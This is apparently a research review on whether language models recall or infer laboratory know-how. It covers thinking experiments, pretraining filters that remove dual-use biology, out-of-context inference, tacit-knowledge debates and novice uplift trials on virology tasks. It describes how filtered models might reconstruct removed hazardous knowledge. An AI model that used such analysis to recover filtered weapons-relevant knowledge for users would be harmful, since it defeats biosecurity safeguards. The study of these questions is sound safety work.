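In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts the models had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded.

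The models trained to think became more consistent, giving the correct answer in most or all of their eight tries more often than before. More varied guesses would make at least one correct answer more likely, but could not alone have produced this consistency. Variety may explain the results for the Gemma models, which had no special training in thinking and were only prompted to write out their steps. They became more likely to get a fact right at least once but less likely to get it right every time.

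This suggests that recalling through thinking is partly a trained skill, which fits the evidence that RL can improve recall. Models may also have room to improve at it. Ma and Hewitt found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's scores on two sets of factual questions by 1.1 and 1.3 points but did not help on mathematics. They suspect the model had already learned to reason well about mathematics from being trained on it.

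*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support from a different kind of experiment, which gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on English questions with answers longer than one token. The first token gives away part of the answer, so some corrections may be lucky completions. But the models could also fix most of the corrected errors by thinking, as we would expect if the answers were stored but hard to reach.

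Inference is harder to rule out. As Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it, so thinking would fail on such facts whether it works by inference or retrieval. The comparison also depends on few cases, since the shares in the table imply that GPT-5 had failed to encode only about 100 of the facts and Gemini-3-Pro about 40.

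A more serious limitation is that the researchers chose facts that are hard to guess. Nobody can deduce the name of a band's bassist, so the study could hardly have found much inference. It is good evidence that thinking can work as a way of remembering, but it is little evidence about questions where deduction is possible, such as the one about the student's gel.

### What a model gains from the words it writes

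In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how thinking helps. They compared three models with thinking switched on and off, which kept each model's stored knowledge the same. The models answered 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions about simple relations, such as who wrote a book.

With up to 100 tries per question, thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and the advantage often grew with the number of tries. Thinking therefore led the models to answers they rarely or never gave without it. It did not help more on the SimpleQA-Verified questions that need several steps or some reasoning than on the simple ones. That counts against deduction as the main cause, although there were too few of these questions for a precise comparison.

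The researchers then replaced the thinking of one model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy was still higher than without thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified it was 0.262 with the filler and 0.206 without, and on EntityQuestions the filler raised it to 0.554 from 0.457. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered and not just the switch into thinking mode. A model does a limited amount of computation before each token, so the extra tokens probably helped by giving it more computation before it answered.

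With its own thinking, the model scored 0.279 and 0.569 on nearly the same questions, so meaningless filler gave it most of the benefit on a first try. But over many tries, filler of any length did worse than real thinking, and on SimpleQA-Verified the filler became less useful beyond about 2,000 tokens.

A model can use the extra computation from filler to infer an answer even when no reasoning appears on the page, so a gain from filler does not prove recall. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), researchers prompted the open model Kimi K2.5 to write filler before answering problems with systems of equations. Where it complied, counting as filler raised its accuracy from 28.7% to 45.8%, and it cannot have stored the solutions to all those equations. The effect is not universal, since *Think Fast* (2026) reports practically no benefit from filler for frontier models across a range of benchmarks.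 But where it occurs, it shows that a model can do some inference without writing it down. Switching thinking off, as Calderon and colleagues did in their encoding test, may therefore not prevent inference completely.

### Related facts, true and invented

The content of the thinking helped as well. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini-2.5-Flash had mentioned while thinking, removed those that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with thinking off. These facts recovered most of the improvement in pass@k, while meaningless text of similar length did much worse.

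In one example, researchers asked a model to name the tenth king of Nepal. It answered incorrectly without thinking, but when allowed to think, it listed the kings in order and got the right one. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers gave it the list without the statement that named the tenth king. When they replaced the list with filler, it named the seventh king.

Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, because related facts make the right one easier to recall. But counting through a list of kings is also a small inference, so recall and inference can be hard to separate even in a question this simple. Similarly, the student's model might recall the problem of blocked enzymes by listing everything that could go wrong with a leaf sample, then infer that this problem fits a gel with a working control.

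Priming may not work as well on harder questions, since facts from small models' own thinking did not significantly help them solve Li and colleagues' science problems.

Priming can also do harm, because a model may invent the facts it primes itself with. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check each fact in the thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of attempts when every checked fact was true, and in 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

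Part of that gap arises because hard questions lead to both invented facts and wrong answers. When the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, the gap shrank but remained. They did not insert false facts themselves, so the result does not prove that invented facts caused the wrong answers. It does suggest a practical use, since choosing only attempts whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%.

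If the model invents a fact, such as that DNA from spinach falls apart within an hour, its advice could lead the student to spend a day repeating the extraction when she only needed to dilute the sample. She would have no easy way to notice the error, because the rest of the argument could be sensible.

### From encyclopaedic facts to failed experiments

Both studies used short questions with a single correct answer, but troubleshooting requires weighing several causes in a particular situation. The student's model may recall every common cause of a missing band, but no encyclopaedia describes her gel, so the model still has to work out which cause applies.

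The five profiles therefore apply better to the facts used in a diagnosis than to the diagnosis itself. A model could get the diagnosis wrong just by weighing those facts badly or just by failing to recall the right cause.

The studies are still relevant to laboratory advice, because deduction requires facts. If frontier models fail to recall a quarter or more of these simple facts without thinking, they probably fail to recall some laboratory facts too, and thinking would help them recall those. So when models trained to think do better on the Virology Capabilities Test than older ones, we can't attribute the gain to deduction without knowing how much of it comes from better recall.

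### The closest existing work

*K-Bench* (2026) lists several of the many tests of laboratory procedure, including tests of planning a protocol and of finding an inserted error. But no published study appears to have tested whether models had encoded the facts behind a set of troubleshooting problems and then compared their answers with thinking on and off. Sivakumar and colleagues included 29 troubleshooting tasks but tested every model with web search and thinking on, so their results cannot separate recall from inference.

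The nearest thing to such a study is *Identity or Evidence?* (Brilli and Georgila, 2026), which ran Claude Opus 5 on several life-science tests with the names in the questions hidden and the evidence left in place. A model that reasons from the evidence should do about as well without the names.

In one task, the model had to pick from a list the gene responsible for a trait. It was right 74.2% of the time with the names and 8.2% when they were hidden, slightly below chance. The prompt contained little besides the names, so the model had little to reason from. In a task where the prompt included the DNA or protein sequences needed for the answer, hiding the names made no detectable difference. On 96 questions about research papers, accuracy was 99% with or without names when the prompt included the key passage. When every word of the passage except the names was blacked out, accuracy was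 53.1%, and it fell to 39.6% when the names were hidden too.

Brilli and Georgila gave the model genetic data about a drug target and a disease, and asked it to predict whether a drug programme had advanced beyond mid-stage clinical trials. The model was right 78.3% of the time when it had both the data and the names of the target and disease. With the data alone, it was right 53.1% of the time, about what it would get by always giving the more common answer. With the names alone, it was right 83.6% of the time. When they asked it only to recall what had happened, its answers agreed with its predictions about 94% of the time. Anyone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model was good at interpreting genetic data.

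Hiding names removes information that a good reasoner would use. This problem also affects an experiment in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026), in which made-up words replaced the scientific terms in quantitative problems. Accuracy fell from 55–88% to 2.5–14%, although the mathematics was unchanged. The paper treats this as evidence of recognition instead of reasoning, but a human scientist who did not know whether a quantity was a temperature or a voltage might also fail to choose the right equation. If "sample X" replaced "spinach" in the student's question, the model could still deduce that the sample was at fault, but it could not know that blocking substances were a likely reason.

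### What a laboratory study would need

A better study would start from real failed experiments with causes confirmed in the lab. For each one, specialists would list the facts a good diagnosis requires and find a published passage for each fact. Researchers could then test whether a model had encoded those facts and whether it could recall them in both directions.

The encoding test would need some changes, because a manual's sentence about leaf extracts is much easier to guess from context than a bassist's name. A model might complete the sentence correctly without having stored it. One control would be to give the same passages to scientists from other fields. If they could usually fill in the missing words, so could a model that had never read the passages.

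Unpublished know-how, like the protocols in OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, poses a different problem because there is no public passage for a model to complete. Researchers could still test a model on the general facts behind each answer, such as what a particular chemical does to an enzyme, but they could not show that the laboratory's own trick was absent from the training data.

The main experiment would give a model the same problem under several conditions: with thinking off, with thinking on, with filler, and with the relevant facts listed in the prompt. The list would also include facts that do not apply, so that it does not give away the answer. If the model could solve most problems with the list and thinking off, its main difficulty would have been recall. If it still needed to think after receiving the list, it would be using the thinking for something more, such as ruling out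 causes or judging which was most likely.

Each problem would also need a second version in which one detail changes the answer, such as the student's gel with an empty control lane. If a model gave the familiar advice for the second version with thinking off but the correct advice with thinking on, that would be good evidence of inference.

Computing would cost little. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of profiling a frontier model on all 2,150 facts at about $500. Most of the expense would be the time of scientists, who would have to confirm the causes, find the passages and agree on which answers to accept when a failed experiment has more than one plausible explanation.

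## What happens when the relevant text is left out of training

A model that can complete a sentence from a kit manual was probably trained on the manual, but its advice may not depend on that text. The most direct test is to remove the manual and everything like it from the corpus and train a new model. The new model should lack the know-how if it came from those documents, but should still have some of it if the model can work it out from other material.

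Data filtering means removing chosen material before training. Researchers mostly study it as a safeguard, so their experiments concern either knowledge that might help someone do harm or a harmless stand-in subject.

### The same model with and without the documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion mixed more web pages with academic papers, encyclopaedia articles and examples of following instructions. They trained one model on all of this text and the others on the same text without documents on certain areas of biology.

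The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology, to measure how much knowledge was missing. The questions are meant to be fairly harmless but to serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178. The researchers built the blocklist by having a language model extract specialised terms from about 15,000 papers on the target subjects. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the flagged documents, and those it classifies as harmless go back into the corpus. The strictest version of the filter skips the second stage and discards everything flagged, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The researchers repeated some of the remaining documents when training the filtered models, so that every model trained on the same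 number of tokens.

| Test | Unfiltered | Blocklist only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice, screened for shortcuts | 42.97% | 35.37% | 35.25% |
| WMDP-Bio, options never shown together | 36.34% | 24.44% | 25.74% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.37% |

Random guessing scores 25% on either version of WMDP-Bio. On the version that never shows the answer options together, the filtered models did no better than guessing, though their general ability was about the same as the unfiltered model's. So most of what the unfiltered model knew about the subjects it was tested on had come from a small part of its training data.

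In tests on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of those on the target subjects, but only about half of what it flagged was on those subjects. It must therefore have removed plenty of neighbouring biology, including material from which a model might have inferred the answers. Restoring harmless documents in the second stage barely changed the WMDP-Bio scores, which suggests that the target documents themselves mattered most. But O'Brien and colleagues deliberately set the classifier to remove too much rather than too little, so both versions probably removed some of the indirect evidence.

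All the filtered models in this comparison had the target documents removed from both the general web text and the more scientific material used at the end of training, so the scores don't show which of the two supplied the knowledge. This matters for the later-training explanation because the material used at the end resembles the scientific text that commercial developers add after the general corpus.

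### Whether the remaining score is knowledge

On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models still scored about 10 points above chance. This could be because a model can infer some answers from general biology, or because of the way the questions are written.

Many WMDP-Bio questions can be guessed from the answer options alone. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. To find the most guessable questions, O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the four options without the question. These models scored between 50% and 55%, about twice the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly, leaving 868. The unfiltered model scored about 73% on the removed questions and about 43% on the rest. Even the model trained with the strict filter got 49% of the removed questions right.

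Some clues must have survived this screening, because a question was removed only if all three models got it right. The published scores imply that the three models, seeing only the options, got about 27%, 29% and 34% of the remaining 868 questions right. The best of these scores is close to the filtered models' 35%, so clues in the options might explain the filtered models' whole advantage over chance.

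The version that produced chance-level scores was designed to avoid this problem. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so the model could not compare the options. They adjusted these probabilities for answer length and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. They also left out questions that make no sense without the full list of options, such as those that include "all of the above".

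A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed examples of exam questions, leaving it unfamiliar with the format. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and one of the filtered models further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents with the target biology removed. Both models improved by about two points, so the gap between them remained.

### Using information supplied in the prompt

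O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract, so they could still read and apply a technical passage even though they lacked the facts.

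This test requires little expertise, because the researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract in hand. Someone can read that leaf extracts block the PCR enzyme and repeat it without being able to diagnose a failed gel. Still, the result shows why a filtered model with a search tool may be able to answer questions about the filtered material when the information is easy to find. Search may help less with know-how that is hard to find, since there may be no abstract to retrieve.

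The filtered models also resisted later retraining on the removed subjects much better than models whose safeguards the researchers had added after training.

### Remarks buried in other documents

Removing whole documents is a poor test of the pooling explanation if the know-how is in passing remarks. A classifier used to filter out documents about PCR would probably keep a thesis on forest ecology, including its footnote about diluting leaf samples. Models can learn a surprising amount from short fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from bits of French in English web pages.

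Rathi and Radford (2026) describe this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where they tested a filter that can remove a single phrase. They chose medicine as a harmless subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping related biology. For some models they removed whole medical documents from the training data, and for others they removed only the medical tokens, wherever they appeared.

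The researchers measured the damage by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical articles as well as a filtered one. It would need about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train the largest model with medical tokens removed, and about one thirtieth of that used to train the largest model with medical documents removed. This comparison slightly favours filtering by token, which acts directly on the text that the measure uses, so the researchers also gave the largest models exams. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. When the models wrote answers to common health questions, those with medical tokens removed were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while removing whole documents had a milder effect.

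This is some of the best evidence that models gather knowledge from fragments. The documents left in the corpus were mostly about something else, but the models still learned some medicine from the medical phrases in them. The clinical exam questions are also closer to troubleshooting than most WMDP-Bio questions are, since many involve diagnosing a patient from a description.

Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models, but larger models may still be better at inferring what the filter removed. Each filtered model was compared with an unfiltered one, and a larger unfiltered model learns more medicine from the same kind of text. The gap can therefore widen even if the filtered models also get better at inference. *DETER* (2026) reports experiments on medical knowledge with models of up to about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and cautions that its scaling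 trends may not extend to larger models or to hazardous subjects.

### What developers report about their own filtering

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one without it. At the size they call medium, removing the material lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Performance on general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, code and prose did not drop significantly.

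Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8. Two thirds of the advantage over chance therefore remained. The filter may have missed relevant documents, or the models may have inferred answers from ordinary science or used clues in the answer options. The researchers do not report screening the questions for such clues, so we can't tell from this result which of these explains the remaining advantage.

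They also found that a classifier can do well on test documents and still filter training data poorly. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of their classifiers on artificial test documents. But when they used it as a second check on documents that another classifier had flagged, the resulting models did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained without filtering. They suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real web pages. So if a filtered model keeps its know-how, the filter may have removed the wrong documents.

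Other leading developers have disclosed less. By 2025, several had mentioned filtering harmful material, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result.

### Inferring a city from its distances

Even a perfect filter removes only what a document states explicitly. Suppose a developer deletes every passage recommending dilution for leaf samples, but keeps thousands of laboratory records. Some records describe students who diluted their leaf DNA and got a band, while others describe students who didn't dilute it and got nothing. Together the records support the deleted advice, even though none of them states it.

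*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether models can draw such conclusions. Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from training documents that are not in the prompt. It is inductive when the model has to combine many indirect observations. In the paper's formal version, the training documents all depend on a hidden fact z, but none of them states it. The test questions also depend on z, but they take a different form from the documents, and the prompt contains none of the documents. A model can answer the questions well only if it has learned z.

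In the best-known experiment, researchers hid the identities of five cities, including Paris, by giving them meaningless names such as "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5 on statements of each city's distance and direction from places called by their ordinary names.

A single distance isn't enough to locate a city. Paris is roughly 5,800 km from New York, but so is every other point on a circle around New York. A distance from Tokyo gives a second circle, which crosses the first at two points, and a third distance rules out one of them. To make the task harder, the researchers added some error to each distance and used only places at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't copy the answer from a nearby place.

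After training on about 5,000 such statements per city, the models correctly named the mystery city 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had learned to answer questions about food, putting an average probability of 57% on a typical food of the right country when the other options came from neighbouring countries. Their training had covered only distances and directions, and they did not write out any steps before answering.

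The models probably made the inference during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt and asked the same questions of a GPT-3.5 that hadn't been trained on them, it essentially failed, though they didn't let it write out its reasoning. So by the time someone asks about City 50337, the answer may already be in the model's parameters, even though no document contained it, and the model may be recalling an earlier inference. If researchers remove every statement of a fact and the model still knows it, the model has inferred it at some point, but not necessarily while answering.

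### Where this kind of inference fails

The researchers tried four other tasks, with mixed results. In one, they trained GPT-3.5 models on the results of individual coin tosses. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence, so the models had to combine a lot of weak evidence. Their answers were often wrong, but the probabilities they gave to "0.8" were enough to identify the coin for 22 of the 24 models. In another task, models trained on the inputs and outputs of functions with meaningless names could write correct definitions of most of the simple ones, such as x + 14, but struggled with more complicated formulas.

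The models did poorly, though better than chance, when there was no name to attach the hidden fact to. In that task, each training example came from one of two functions, and the models had to identify the pair with nothing to indicate that there were two. Scattered laboratory records would often be more like this, since nobody labels them as evidence about the same hidden cause.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. Even so, *Connecting the Dots* judged that models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. That judgement is more than two years old and is weak evidence about current models.

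Troubleshooting more often means reasoning from an observation back to its cause, which philosophers call abduction. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained two OpenAI models on descriptions of three invented chatbots, but not on any examples of their conversation. One, called Pangolin, always replied in German. Another gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and the third used words beginning with vowels. The researchers then showed the models sample replies and asked which chatbot had written them.

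After seeing at least one German reply, GPT-4o named Pangolin in 84% or more of its answers. But it had already named Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any reply, and it failed to identify the other two chatbots. The smaller GPT-4o mini identified none of them. GPT-4o's one success may not have required much reasoning. Imran and colleagues point out that training could have tied the name Pangolin closely to German, just as a model might associate leaves and a missing band with dilution. They suggest asking the model which chatbot would not have written the replies, because a simple association wouldn't help it answer that question.

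In another experiment, the descriptions made later training more effective. The researchers trained GPT-4o in rounds to use more words beginning with vowels. A version already trained on descriptions of the vowel chatbot reached 50% after four rounds, while a version without that training took seven. If scientific training works similarly, removing documents from the corpus could also make later training on expert examples less effective.

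### Why both sets of results can be right

The filtered models lacked the knowledge that the filter removed from their training data, while GPT-3.5 learned something that no document contained. These results don't conflict, because the problems the models faced differed in several ways.

The kind of knowledge matters most. Many WMDP-Bio questions are about what a particular study found, which a model can't deduce from general biology, just as it can't deduce who played bass in a band. A city's position, by contrast, can be deduced from its distances to other cities. Diagnosing the student's gel requires both a deduction from the control and a fact about leaves.

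O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise facts that a model learns from a small share of its documents, but works badly for general tendencies. They found that a model whose developers had filtered out toxic text was only slightly harder to retrain to produce harmful answers than an unfiltered one. Comparing a failed sample with a working control is closer to a general tendency, and a biology filter would not remove descriptions of it from other fields.

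The amount of indirect evidence also differed greatly. GPT-3.5 trained on thousands of statements about each city, all relevant and almost all in the same form. A filtered corpus contains only the hints the filter missed, spread among hundreds of millions of unrelated documents. This might make it much harder to infer what was removed, although the variety of a real corpus could help.

Finally, the models differed in ability. In both studies of inference, the more capable model did better. The filtered models were small, had no training in reasoning and chose their answers without writing out any steps. Small models have been much better at combining two facts when they could write down the intermediate step. The filtering experiments therefore show what happens when a model that can't reason well loses its sources, but not how much a model like GPT-6 Astra could reconstruct by thinking for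 several pages.

### What a test on a frontier reasoning model would add

A frontier developer could answer this by training a large model twice, once with the documents on one narrow subject and once without them, and giving both versions the same training in reasoning. The developer would need the unfiltered version to measure what the filtering changed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers left some viral genomes out of its training data. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done with those genomes, because there is no unfiltered version.

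The subject could be something harmless, such as extracting DNA from plants. The developer would remove every passage saying that leaf extracts block the PCR enzyme or that dilution helps, including footnotes and any examples that experts had written for later training. It would then test both models, with thinking on and off, on new troubleshooting problems and on altered versions in which the familiar advice is wrong.

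If the filtered model did badly on the leaf problems with thinking off but nearly matched the ordinary model with thinking on, the gain would be good evidence of inference. In an ordinary model, the extra thinking might only help it recall a manual, but the filtered model would not have been trained on one. If the filtered model stayed far behind even with thinking on, the missing documents would have been supplying something that reasoning could not replace. If it did just as well with thinking off, it probably learned the advice from indirect evidence during training, or the filter missed something.

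The developer could then train more versions, each time removing more of the indirect evidence, such as the records of which leaf samples had worked. A gradual decline in performance would suggest that the model had been combining hints. If performance fell only once the basic chemistry of PCR was removed, deduction from general principles would be the better explanation.

The obstacle is cost, because each version of a frontier model would need its own full pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a contract worth $476,000, but their models were far smaller than the leading ones. A cheaper start would be to train two mid-sized models, one with text on a harmless subject and one without it, and then give both the same practice in mathematical reasoning, which can raise science scores without adding scientific facts. If the gap between their scores on that subject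 narrowed, there would be good reason to pay for the larger experiment.

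## How much laboratory skill can be put into words

Written tests and filtering experiments measure the advice a model gives, but a person has to carry that advice out. To follow the instruction "dilute your DNA tenfold", the student with the empty lane has to measure out a few millionths of a litre accurately, keep stray DNA out of the tube and recognise a faint band. If people can learn such things only by practice, good advice will do little for someone who has never worked in a laboratory, wherever the model got that advice.

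### The case that documents are not enough

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that access to information was never the main obstacle to biological weapons. She studies biodefence at George Mason University and has interviewed scientists from the former American and Soviet weapons programmes.

Her main example is an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute designed for production at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The institute sent extensive protocols and samples, but the staff at Stepnogorsk could not make the weapon until a team of the designers came to work alongside them. Reaching production took five years. Adapting the protocol to the site's equipment, staff and local conditions took three additional years of experiments, and the result still differed from the original.

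*Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, describes another Soviet facility, which recruited leading virologists. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists trained them. Veterans of the American programme, which had no such teachers, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades.

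Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains these delays by where tacit knowledge resides. Some of it is personal, and its holder may not be aware of it. A technician might always tilt a tube in a way that protects the sample, and a newcomer might pick up the habit after months at the next bench without either of them noticing. Some is divided among the members of a team, so it tends to disappear when they separate. And some lies in how an organisation works, for example in whether its staff are free to discuss their failures. Secret programmes are usually bad at this because avoiding detection gets in the way of learning.

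If pooling many authors' writing works as its supporters believe, a model could in principle recover some of the team's knowledge and give advice that draws on more than any one author knew. But the team's members would need to have written down their parts, and people rarely write down habits they don't know they have.

She also argues that novices can't tell good advice from bad. If a model told the student to double the amount of enzyme, the student would have no reason to doubt it. Even correct instructions need adjusting to the local water, equipment and reagents, which takes experience.

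The harm this does depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose a task has ten steps, each needing one piece of advice, and the user follows all of it without noticing any errors. If a model has an independent 80% chance of being right at each step, it gets all ten right only about 11% of the time. At 97%, that rises to about 74%. The argument is therefore strong for unreliable models but weakens as models improve.

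The Soviet history is good evidence that documents and samples can be insufficient even for a state. But the visiting designers could also answer questions, and the episode doesn't show how much of their help consisted of demonstrations and how much they could have given by telephone. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself also stresses that making a weapon in a factory requires more than producing a small amount of something in a laboratory.

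One of her own interviews suggests that step-by-step questions can draw out knowledge, at least in outline, that an expert would otherwise leave unsaid. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. When she had him go through the process from beginning to end, he kept thinking of more things they would need to know, and concluded that it was not so simple. She tells the story to make a different point, that experts underestimate the difficulty.

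### The case that most of it can be described

In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the assumption that developing biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. They point to people without formal expertise who completed complex technical work, including a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011. They also review past efforts to document how scientists construct pathogens, and argue that text can convey how to do such tasks.

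From these cases they drew up a list of "elements of success", such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures, that a language model can describe. They then talked with three models from 2024 about a laboratory task involving a virus, and judged the models' guidance accurate from start to finish.

Their examples refute the strong claim that nobody can do demanding technical work without a teacher, but they don't show how often people who try it succeed. Anyone who looks for self-taught successes will find some, while those who gave up usually leave no record. Explosives are also an imperfect comparison because chemicals don't grow. Olvera explains in *Tacit Knowledge* that a trace of contamination a chemist could ignore can multiply in a biological culture until it overwhelms everything else.

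Olvera gives an opposing example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody. A reader with laboratory experience replied that the cult was unusually incompetent, so this case may be no more typical than the Norwegian one.

The conversations with models are also limited evidence. They show that a model can produce instructions that two specialists consider accurate. But nobody had to follow the instructions, so the study didn't test Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that a novice might fail even with correct instructions.

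Part of the disagreement is over what "tacit knowledge" means. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that some analysts define it as tips that experts haven't written down but easily could, and then claim that a model can supply it. She accepts that scientists working together can put some of their tacit knowledge into words, but thinks the rest matters more. Revill and Jefferson took a middle position, arguing that information and communications technology had eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge but not all of it.

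People disagree about how much bodily skill ordinary laboratory work takes. Olvera gives the example of a protocol instruction to pipette "gently". How gently depends on the molecule, the liquid and the instrument, and experienced scientists adjust their thumb pressure by feel. One reader called this a slight exaggeration, since most solutions need only basic hand-eye coordination and some knowledge of the pipette.

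Both could be right about different tasks. A model can tell the student to keep the tip of her pipette away from the barely visible pellet of DNA, which may be most of what she needs to know. She still has to do it, and she may lose a few pellets while she learns. But advice can be useful or dangerous without replacing practice. It may be enough to tell a beginner what went wrong, so that she needs five attempts instead of fifty.

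### Fluent in the talk of a field

A language model resembles a person who has listened to virologists for years but has never done an experiment. Harry Collins, the sociologist who divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, says such a person has interactional expertise, meaning they can talk fluently about a field but cannot practise it. He contrasts this with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work.

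Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent many years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, and in 2006 he and one of those physicists answered the same technical questions in writing. Nine researchers in the field compared the answers. Seven could not tell which were the physicist's, and the other two picked Collins's, even though he could not have built a detector.

The VCT is close to a test of interactional expertise, since its questions call for the advice that virologists give each other in conversation. If models have this expertise, their scores are evidence that they can advise. The scores don't measure whether the person being advised can do the work, just as Collins's success would not have helped a beginner align a laser.

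The description fits models imperfectly, though, because Collins thinks that people acquire this fluency by talking with practitioners for a long time, and that reading the literature gives them less. Papers leave out much of what insiders take for granted, such as which published results nobody believes. Models learned mostly by reading, although some of what they read was conversation on forums. On BenchBench-Protocol, they are comparatively weak at judging which approach an expert would favour, which is also the sort of thing people learn through conversation. On the other hand, no person is fluent in as many fields as a leading model.

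Models can sometimes improve laboratory work, rather than just talk like an expert, when someone else carries out the experiments. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a routine molecular biology protocol over several rounds of experiments. The model's changes made the protocol 79 times as efficient, though the people running the experiments already had the necessary laboratory skills.

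The natural way to measure how much laboratory skill can be put into words is to compare novices whose expert adviser can only type with novices whose expert stands beside them. None of the trials with language models included the first group, so when novices fail with a model's help, we can't tell whether a human adviser limited to text would have done any better.

### Novices at a keyboard

The trials measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than with their other resources. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had several leading models from 2025 with novices who had only the internet. The tasks came from eight biology tests and were all done on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without the models.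 Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, were split between the two conditions and mostly did one long task each. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without the models to just over 17% with them, roughly three and a half times as high. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which slightly exaggerates the difference in accuracy.

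On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without them, while experts averaged 22.2%. Novices with models also outscored experts on a similar test about human pathogens, 41.3% to 31.0%, but experts did better on routine molecular biology, 32.5% to 25.3%. Experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so these comparisons may favor the novices.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of the novices who could consult it. About 83% of the participants with models tried to verify the output, and Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. So these novices apparently had trouble judging advice, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect. In this setting, however, they lost points partly by rejecting good advice.

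On one long virology task, the novices scored about the same with models (53.4%) as without (58.2%). The researchers had given everyone the key paper, which they suspect removed most of the models' advantage. If so, much of the models' help on other tasks may have been finding the right information. Model refusals and problems with the instructions make this result less reliable than the others.

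Before this study, Anthropic had reported notable uplift in its own trials, in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants. All of this evidence comes from written answers and plans, which require no manual skill.

### Novices at the bench

Active Site, a research organisation, ran the largest trial in a real laboratory. Models were outscoring virologists on written questions, but nobody knew whether a novice could use one to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. The team ran the trial to find out, according to a co-author's account published by METR (2026).

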